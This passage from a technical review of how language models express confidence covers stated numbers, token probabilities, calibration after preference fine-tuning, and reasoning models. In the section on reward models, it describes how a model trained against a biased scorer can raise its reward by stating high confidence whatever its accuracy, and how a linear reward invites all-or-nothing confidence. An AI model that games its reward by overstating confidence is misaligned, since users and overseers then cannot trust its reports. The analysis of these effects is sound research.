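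Unusual scales gave worse results. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, replies clustered even closer to the top, and the ratio fell for every model. On a scale from 3 to 38, where only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the replies, and up to 21% of a model's replies were well outside the range. The instructions seem to only partly override the models' tendency to write certain numbers.

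### Averaging over the digits

A model that writes "95" may have come close to writing "85", and the text doesn't show this. The token probabilities do. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use them to replace the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

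Suppose the model writes "95". For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. Weighting each digit by its probability gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 for the tens and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 for the units, so the confidence is 91%.

This formula is an approximation because it uses the probabilities of the units digit after a 9, which might be different after an 8. An ordinary interface gives only the probabilities that follow the digits the model wrote. The formula also assumes that each digit is a separate token, and a reply of "100" must be handled separately. Where a whole number is one token, a program can average over the numbers directly. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-3's five most probable tokens, which lowered the calibration error of the stated numbers from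 0.164 to 0.146 on the questions with several right answers.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topics of questions, and one on whether products match a search. The table gives averages over the four tasks. "Token probability of the label" means the answer likelihood of the chosen category.

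| Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE | Share of scores on the five commonest values | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Average over digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated number, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Stated number, mean of four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% | 6.8 |

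The method nearly eliminates repeated values, but it raises AUROC by only 0.9 points over the plain stated number. It gains 4.7 points over the label's token probability. Asking for two guesses gave better AUROC and ECE than either and needs only text. So the stated numbers mainly lacked information about correctness, which a finer scale can't supply.

Finer steps help with setting a threshold. On one of the sentiment tasks, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values. To be at least 98% accurate, a system would have to reject 39.7% of the answers using the plain stated numbers and 28.1% using the average over digits. This example favours the average, because rejecting 23.6% with the plain numbers already gave 97.9% accuracy.

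The method needs an interface that returns token probabilities, which rules out most of the strongest closed models. Merdjanovska and colleagues couldn't use it on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this reason. With token probabilities, one could also use P(True), which Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test. The method may also add little after training with Li and colleagues' loss, since a model that minimised that loss perfectly would put all its probability on one number, and averaging would just return that number.

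### Tied scores and ranking measures

Repeated confidence values also affect how papers rank the methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues' main measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the least confident ones. When a method produces only a few different scores, the curve has wide gaps between points, and the area depends on how the program fills them.

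Many published programs join the points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for using steps instead, because a threshold can't separate answers with the same score. On Qwen3-32B, the frequency of the answer among four samples ranked best of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and worst with steps (0.683). The plain stated number fell from 0.758 to 0.713, while the label's token probability stayed at 0.723.

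A stepped curve is right for a system that uses only a threshold. A system could also reject some of the tied answers at random, which would bring it close to the straight line between two points. This doesn't work for the most confident group. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything, so the last line rises towards 100%, but randomly rejecting answers from this group doesn't change its accuracy. The problem affects the agreement of four samples most because its most confident group is often very large.

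AUROC involves the same choice. Counting each tie as half a win is equivalent to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, while giving ties no credit is equivalent to joining them with steps. Researchers who compare stated confidence with token probabilities should therefore report how they treat ties and how many different values each signal takes.

### What the stated number reflects

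Stated confidence could come from the model's own uncertainty, from visible signs that a question is hard, or from habit. Lin and colleagues looked for the first of these in GPT-3. Its stated confidence correlated only moderately with its answer likelihood across sub-tasks, so it wasn't simply a copy of that probability. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, this model had a Brier score of 0.177, clearly worse than the 0.127 for confidence GPT-3 stated in words (lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the scores were almost equal (0.297 and 0.290), so the visible features could explain nearly as much there.

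GPT-3 did almost as well with 50 examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. Fifty examples are too few for a model to learn much about which sums it gets wrong, so Lin and colleagues infer that it already had relevant information and learned from the examples how to express it.

*Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) compares a model's internal confidence, based on token probabilities, with the certainty it states on a scale of phrases such as "very certain" and "very uncertain". The paper calls agreement between the two "confidence-probability alignment". When internal confidence is high but the model states that it is very uncertain, the paper calls this "internal overconfidence". Alignment differs from calibration because the two measures can agree even when the answer is wrong, as when a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99 and states that it is very certain.

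More recent work suggests that models often have better information about their uncertainty than they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a linear probe can read from a model's activations both how likely an answer is to be correct and how much confidence the model is about to state, but that the two lie in unrelated directions. If that holds generally, the problem is partly that models fail to express information they already have, which would help explain why Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 examples.

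A model's stated confidence may also depend little on its answer. Before training, Llama's average AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.592 when it answered first and 0.595 when it stated its confidence first. Seeing its own answer made almost no difference, as one would expect if its confidence mostly reflected the question. After training, its AUROC was clearly higher when it answered first. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found evidence of a weak link between confidence and answer, since their models gave four competing options confidences that added up to far more than 100%.

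Users can check this on their own model by replacing some of its answers with plausible wrong ones and asking for its confidence again. If the scores barely change, they reflect how hard the question looks. They may still be good enough for choosing which questions to send to a person, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

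## What preference fine-tuning does to each signal

Most chat models go through preference fine-tuning before anyone outside the company measures their confidence. There is good evidence that this makes token probabilities a worse measure of a model's uncertainty, although a simple correction repairs much of the damage. Stated confidence remains usable only for some models and some ways of asking, though it is commonly said to remain usable in general.

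### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Before preference fine-tuning, the probabilities of option letters can be very well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues gave their base models multiple-choice questions with options labelled (A), (B) and so on, and read the probability of each label. The largest model was well calibrated across BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, the logic questions of LogiQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and including five solved examples in the prompt also improved it. High accuracy doesn't seem to explain the good calibration, because the two had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks.

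The question format mattered. The model has to see the options before it chooses, and each option should correspond to a single token so that the probability isn't split among paraphrases. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Pretraining favours calibration because it minimises cross-entropy, as supervised fine-tuning did in Xie and colleagues' experiment. This loss is lowest when the probability of each token matches how often that token comes next in contexts the model treats alike. Suppose "B" comes next in 70% of these contexts and "C" in 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high in the 30% of contexts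 where "C" comes next.

Strictly speaking, this makes a model calibrated about text. It will be calibrated about facts only if the training text usually has the right answer in that position, as an exam with an answer key does. Kadavath and colleagues used a format much like an exam of this kind, which may be part of why it worked.

### The same measurements after fine-tuning

In the best-known comparison, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, ECE on a subset of MMLU was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of an open model, Meta's Llama-2-70B. The chat version's probabilities were generally worse, both on ECE and on the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. The chat version had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *Your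 Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that post-trained models were overconfident on MMLU, in four newer model families.

Other signals based on probability also become less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found P(True) much less well calibrated in chat models than in their base versions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same for sampled answer frequency when the base models answered directly.

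Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on a model that they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its option probabilities looked very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three different sets of questions, with no need for a separate setting for each. Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so that they add up to 1 again:

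$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If one option has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to 0.68 and 0.11 each. The most probable option stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. The result suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left much of the information in them intact. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

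### Why the probabilities become extreme

In RLHF, a reward model first learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Its training loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If 70% of people prefer response B to response C, the average loss is lowest when B scores higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85.

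Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best solution to that problem is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives B and C equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model would write B 70% of the time, the same share as the people who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of B become $e^{8.47}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model would write B almost every time, even though three people in ten preferred C. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same solution.

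Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it spreads to choices the preference data never covered, including the letters of a multiple-choice question, so that the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is right. The formula alone doesn't imply this spread, because people's preferences between two chat responses have little to do with the letters A to D, so experiments are needed to show it. The paper's calibration plots for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO do show marked overconfidence.

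The formula also helps explain why a higher temperature works. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ has the same form as dividing a logit by $T$. In the example with equal starting probabilities, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1, and a temperature of 10 would restore the 70%. Real models don't start from equal probabilities, so a single temperature can correct the tuned probabilities only approximately.

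It also can't change a score that is already exactly 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), the raw confidence on MMLU was 1.0 for 45.7% of the questions put to GPT-4o mini and 22.7% of those put to GPT-4o. A correction that also transforms the scores and fits them to graded answers can do better. One such correction in the same paper kept GPT-4o's ECE at 4.8% or less on every benchmark.

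### Tian and colleagues' comparison

If preference fine-tuning damages the token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a number might avoid the problem. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on five models, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

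They compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Since many of these models were closed and returned no token probabilities, they estimated it by sampling ten answers and using the frequency of the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked the model either for its best guess with a probability or for several guesses with a probability each, and kept the highest. The table gives the ECE for two of the three question sets.

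| Model | TriviaQA, sampled frequency | TriviaQA, stated, one guess | SciQ, sampled frequency | SciQ, stated, one guess | SciQ, stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

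GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell by more than two thirds when it was asked for a single guess. On SciQ, one guess made little difference, and nearly all of the improvement came from asking for four. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of asking for several guesses to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. On TruthfulQA, four guesses cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.445 to 0.198, which is still a large error.

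Phrases worked about as well as numbers. GPT-4 chose from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. The ECE was 0.051 on TriviaQA and 0.148 on SciQ. When they replaced the survey values with GPT-4's actual accuracy for each phrase, measured on separate questions, the ECE on SciQ fell to 0.028. That version needs graded answers, so it can't be compared fairly with methods that don't use any.

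Asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a second turn, after it had given one guess, worsened its calibration on TriviaQA, raising ECE from 0.068 to 0.131. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer didn't improve calibration.

The main limit of the comparison is that for closed models it does not measure token probabilities directly, only how often an answer appears in ten samples. Doubling the samples to 20 for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference, so sampling noise is probably not the main problem. For the Claude models, though, the default settings sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of at least 0.7 would therefore appear in all ten samples, and its frequency would overstate the model's confidence.

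Temperature scaling improved the calibration of these frequencies less than it improved that of the option-letter probabilities in Kadavath and colleagues' study. For GPT-4, it lowered the ECE only from 0.078 to 0.067 on TriviaQA and from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ. One likely reason is that when all ten samples agree, the frequency is 1 and no temperature can lower it.

Better calibration also did little to improve the ranking of answers on TriviaQA. GPT-4's area under the accuracy curve was 0.950 with sampled frequency, 0.937 with stated confidence in one guess and 0.959 with four guesses. With one guess, the area fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama-2-70B-Chat, so sampled frequency was a better basis for deciding which questions those two models should answer. After temperature scaling, sampled frequency had a better Brier score than stated confidence in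 one guess for four of the five models on TriviaQA, but a worse one for four of the five on SciQ.

For 2023 models, the result supports stated confidence mainly on calibration, with short factual answers, and most clearly for the GPT models and Claude 2. A different protocol, such as one that uses real token probabilities, could give a different result.

### Reward models that favour confident statements

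In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result, that RLHF makes stated confidence worse. They asked two pairs of open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. One model in each pair had only supervised fine-tuning. The second then had preference fine-tuning, with DPO in one pair and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF) in the other. The models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wider spread of ratings, while the preference-tuned models gave mostly high ratings.

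To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested how reward models score confidence itself. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. The number was random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and unrelated to the quality of the response. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that can act as a reward model because it was trained with DPO. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

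| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence stated: worse response scores higher | 8% | 25% |
| Worse response with high confidence, better response with low: worse response scores higher | 59% | 36% |
| Better response, shown with high and with low confidence: high scores higher | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response, shown with high and with low confidence: high scores higher | 87% | 59% |

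The last row is the clearest evidence of bias. A good reward model should score a poor response higher when it comes with low confidence, but ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher in 87% of cases. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO.

A model trained against such a scorer can get a higher reward by stating high confidence whatever the question. But none of the prompts in Leng and colleagues' plain PPO run asked for a confidence score, so this bias could have had little direct effect on the numbers. Their explanation is better tested by another run they did with the same biased reward model, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score. The table gives simple averages of their results for Llama-3-8B over six question sets and two prompts, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The last two rows are their remedies.

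| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.549 | 0.387 | 0.560 |
| Plain PPO | 0.592 | 0.355 | 0.562 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.588 | 0.403 | 0.522 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 0.602 | 0.315 | 0.564 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward) | 0.597 | 0.271 | 0.558 |

Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO raised ECE, but it lowered Llama's ECE on average. Across Llama and Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons. Rising accuracy accounts for most of the decrease. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Llama, that sum is 0.936 before PPO and 0.947 after it, so stated confidence probably rose slightly while accuracy rose more. With confidence prompts and the biased reward model, the sum is 0.992 and AUROC drops to nearly 0.5, because the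 model stated close to full confidence for almost everything. These results support the explanation, but they show a strong effect only when the training itself includes stated confidence.

The first remedy, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs, added random high and low confidence scores, and trained the reward model further with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\bigr) - \ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\bigr)$$

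Here $y_c$ is the better response, $y_r$ is the worse one, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence. The loss is low when high confidence raises the score of the better response and lowers the score of the worse one. Computing it doesn't require checking whether any answer is correct. Before this training, the reward model for Llama scored the high-confidence version of a worse response above the low-confidence version in 94% of cases, and afterwards in 38%. The training hardly changed the model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones when the responses had no confidence scores.

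PPO-C, the other remedy, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. The program removes the confidence score from the response, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average is 1.0 and a response earns 2.0, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8, while 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. For a response that earns 0, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −0.8, and 0.1 raises it to 0.8.

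The PPO-C reward has the same weakness as the reward for correct verdicts in Xie and colleagues' GRPO experiment. It is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes it by stating full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise. An above-average score also differs from a correct answer. ECE still improved considerably, perhaps because training stopped well before the model's stated confidence became all-or-nothing.

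Neither remedy moved Llama's AUROC far from the supervised model's 0.560, so most of the gain was in the general level of confidence. A version of PPO-M for DPO did better with Mistral-7B, lowering average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224 and raising average AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. PPO-M also preserved Llama's conversational quality, scoring 8.05 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, compared with 8.00 for plain PPO.

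### How both findings can hold

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled frequency in the same tuned model, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after tuning. Preference fine-tuning could make stated confidence worse and still leave it better calibrated than sampled frequency, provided it harms the frequency more. For example, if tuning raised the ECE of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.15 and that of sampled frequency from 0.05 to 0.25, both papers would be right about that model.

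This is only a possible reconciliation, because neither paper measured both signals before and after tuning. That comparison would be hard to make with a true base model, which often can't state a sensible number. The supervised model that Leng and colleagues started from is a better choice, and anyone with its weights could measure its token probabilities and stated confidence at each stage.

The studies also used different models. Leng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the clearest gains in Tian and colleagues' study came from much more capable closed models whose training is secret. The developers of those models may have rewarded accurate statements of confidence, or the models may have been better at judging their own answers. The way of asking also matters. Tian and colleagues got much of their improvement by requesting several guesses, whereas Leng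 and colleagues asked for one answer and one score.

### Correcting the probabilities

Where token probabilities are available, another option is to correct them. Xiao and colleagues do this after preference fine-tuning, since earlier versions of a model are often unavailable. They train the model further on multiple-choice questions from the relevant field, with the correct letter as the target. In one variant of the method, the model also learns to predict the text of the question, to strengthen its knowledge of the field. They report that this greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly increases it in right ones.

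Too much of this training brings overconfidence back. To describe the limit, Xiao and colleagues imagine the most accurate model that still has an ECE of 0. Models with lower accuracy are in what they call the calibratable regime, where a model can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model with higher accuracy must have some calibration error.

If the ideal model is right 60% of the time, their bounds allow a well-trained model with 55% accuracy to have an ECE from 0 to 0.10. At 65% accuracy, the upper limit is still 0.10, but the ECE can't be 0. Nobody knows the ideal model's accuracy in practice, so the theory is better for explaining the trade-off than for predicting where it begins. The theory also covers only what a model can achieve through its own probabilities. Using a table to convert the top score afterwards doesn't change the chosen option, so it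 can reduce ECE at any level of accuracy.

For models past the limit, Xiao and colleagues add a calibration term to the loss. In every pass through the data, they sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability, measure the accuracy in each bin, and train the model to move its probabilities towards that accuracy. Across several models and preference-tuning methods, this reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. The method and results are for multiple choice, and the training questions must have known answers.

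Luo and colleagues use the base model as a reference instead of known answers. Without changing either model, they search for the temperature that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to those of the base model, which they assume is well calibrated.

Choosing a temperature to match the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's on every question makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models choose different options on some questions. Suppose the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.94 and the other three options 0.02 each, while the base model prefers A and gives B only 0.10. Raising the temperature can bring B down towards 0.25 but never below it, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, at which all four options are equal. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature far too high. The base model's 0.10 may also be a poor estimate of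 whether B is right, since fine-tuning often makes the tuned model more accurate.

Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, this reduced the average ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which was fit using the correct answers, reached 0.098. The two models need not be related. Using the base Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

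One weakness is that an answer is more likely to be right when the models agree on it. A base model that is calibrated over all questions will therefore tend to be underconfident on the questions used for the fit, and the fitted temperature may be too high. The same temperature is also applied to the questions on which the models disagree, which are probably harder and are left out of the fit. A user should still grade a few hundred answers to check the result. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that also uses the base model to correct the tuned model without changing the tuned model's weights.

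Both approaches require the probabilities of the options. This limits their use with closed models, since OpenAI and Google no longer return token probabilities for many of their newer models.

### Models with and without reinforcement learning

A newer comparison bears on whether reinforcement learning improves stated confidence. In *LLM確信度推定の実証分析*, a Japanese conference paper without peer review, 石井, 井之上 and colleagues (2026) followed Tian and colleagues' prompts with newer models. They classed the GPT-4.1 family and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as probably trained with reinforcement learning from preferences, and only Microsoft's Phi-4 as trained without it. The table shows their results on 300 SciQ questions. Sampled frequency is based on ten answers, and stated confidence on a prompt that asks for two guesses.

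| Model | ECE, sampled frequency | ECE, stated | AUROC, sampled frequency | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 or 0.69 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled frequency in all three models that were probably trained with reinforcement learning, but a higher one in Phi-4. The gap for Phi-4 was wider on Japanese multi-step questions, where its ECE was 0.12 with sampled frequency and between 0.46 and 0.48 with stated confidence (the paper gives two values).

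石井 and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning may teach models to state low confidence when they are unsure, but this fits poorly with Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models favour high confidence. The results for a single stated guess also suggest a different explanation. On SciQ, the ECE of the stated confidence was 0.27 for Phi-4 and between 0.18 and 0.25 for the other models, a modest difference. Phi-4 differed at least as much in sampled frequency, where it did better. Stated confidence may therefore look good in the other models partly because preference fine-tuning has made their sampled frequencies worse.

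The grouping is uncertain because it rests on public information, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the training details for these models. 石井 and colleagues placed GPT-4.1 in the first group because GPT-4 had RLHF. These models may also have had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers rather than answers people prefer. Phi-4 is a doubtful example of a model without preference fine-tuning, because Microsoft's technical report describes training it with DPO. It is also the only model in its group, so any other peculiarity of Phi-4 could explain the contrast. As 石井 and colleagues point out, a proper test would need pairs of models that differ only in reinforcement learning.

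Their results also include token probabilities for the GPT-4.1 models, computed as the geometric mean across the answer's tokens. On the Japanese questions, this score gave GPT-4.1 mini an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than sampled frequency (0.22 and 0.78) or any of the three ways of asking for a stated number. On SciQ, asking for two guesses did better than token probabilities on both measures.

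## What changes when the model reasons before answering

Most of the results so far come from models that answer at once or after a few steps. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The token probability of the answer is then usually a much less useful measure of confidence, while stated confidence often becomes a better one.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Let $r$ be a chain of reasoning that the model might write for question $x$. The probability that the model ends up at answer $a$ is a sum over all the chains:

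$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probabilities at the end of a reply give only $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the one chain of reasoning $r$ that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that a sum is 12 and 40% conclude that it is 15, and the model then copies out its conclusion with probability 0.99. Whichever answer it reaches has a probability of 0.99, although the model would reach 12 only about 60% of the time. Multiplying in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens doesn't help, because the product is the probability of one exact text thousands of tokens long.

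The frequency of an answer across samples estimates the left-hand side of the equation, since each sample contains a new chain of reasoning. Developers who use OpenAI's newest models cannot use token probabilities instead, because the interface does not return them when the model reasons.

### Decision tokens that copy the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, examined this effect in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models chose an option letter on common-sense questions or labelled a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". The researchers measured confidence as the probability of that final decision token.

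They fine-tuned each model in two ways, on 500 examples per task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give the right option without reasoning first. In reinforcement learning (GRPO), it reasoned first and received a reward of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, one of the two training tasks. The last row gives the results for the study's remedy.

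| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| GRPO with calibration term | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

GRPO lowered ECE a little, but only because accuracy rose. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 0.97 before GRPO and 0.98 or 0.99 after it. Supervised fine-tuning led to much better calibration, as one would expect from its cross-entropy loss. But the supervised models also didn't reason, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of answering without reasoning.

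Two further experiments isolate the role of the chain of reasoning. Before fine-tuning the models, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each training question. Depending on the model and task, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. The researchers then took questions on which the model had confidently chosen one option and replaced its reasoning with a chain from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

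Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token extracts the conclusion from the reasoning without evaluating it. They also argue that reinforcement learning can't improve the token's calibration because the model never produces a moderately confident reply for training to reinforce. That is true, but a reward for correctness alone wouldn't favour such a reply even if the model produced one. As they note, it would push a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7 upwards each time the answer was right.

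Their remedy removes the decision token from the GRPO loss and gives it a separate cross-entropy loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision is right, and an equal probability for each of the $K$ options if it is wrong. Using equal probabilities instead of a probability of zero for the wrong option is meant to keep the decision consistent with the reasoning before it.

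Compared with plain GRPO, this lowered ECE for every model on all four test sets, by up to 8.4 percentage points, with small changes in accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons. One reason is built into the targets. If a fraction $a$ of decisions is right, the average target for the chosen option is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With two options and 88% accuracy this is 0.94, so a model that fitted the targets perfectly would still be overconfident by 0.06. The 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.071 on the moderation task, close to that figure. Fitting a conversion table to graded answers from the plain GRPO model gave a lower ECE on the same task, 0.041.

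Like other closely clustered scores, these may still rank answers. On the moderation task, the AUROC of the decision token after plain GRPO was only 0.57 for the smallest model but 0.79 and 0.77 for the two larger ones.

### Reasoning models state their confidence better

A chain of reasoning that ends in a confident answer may still contain doubts, and a model that states its confidence afterwards can take them into account. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same four families. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence that began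 the assessment for them.

The clearest evidence comes from factual questions, because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of these questions.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
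| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1-32B (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B (reasoning) | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

The reasoning model had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC in every pair, even where it was less accurate. Across six question sets, Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count deserves slightly less weight because the published figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every question set, so at least one set of results is presumably a copying error. The other pairs still favor the reasoning model.

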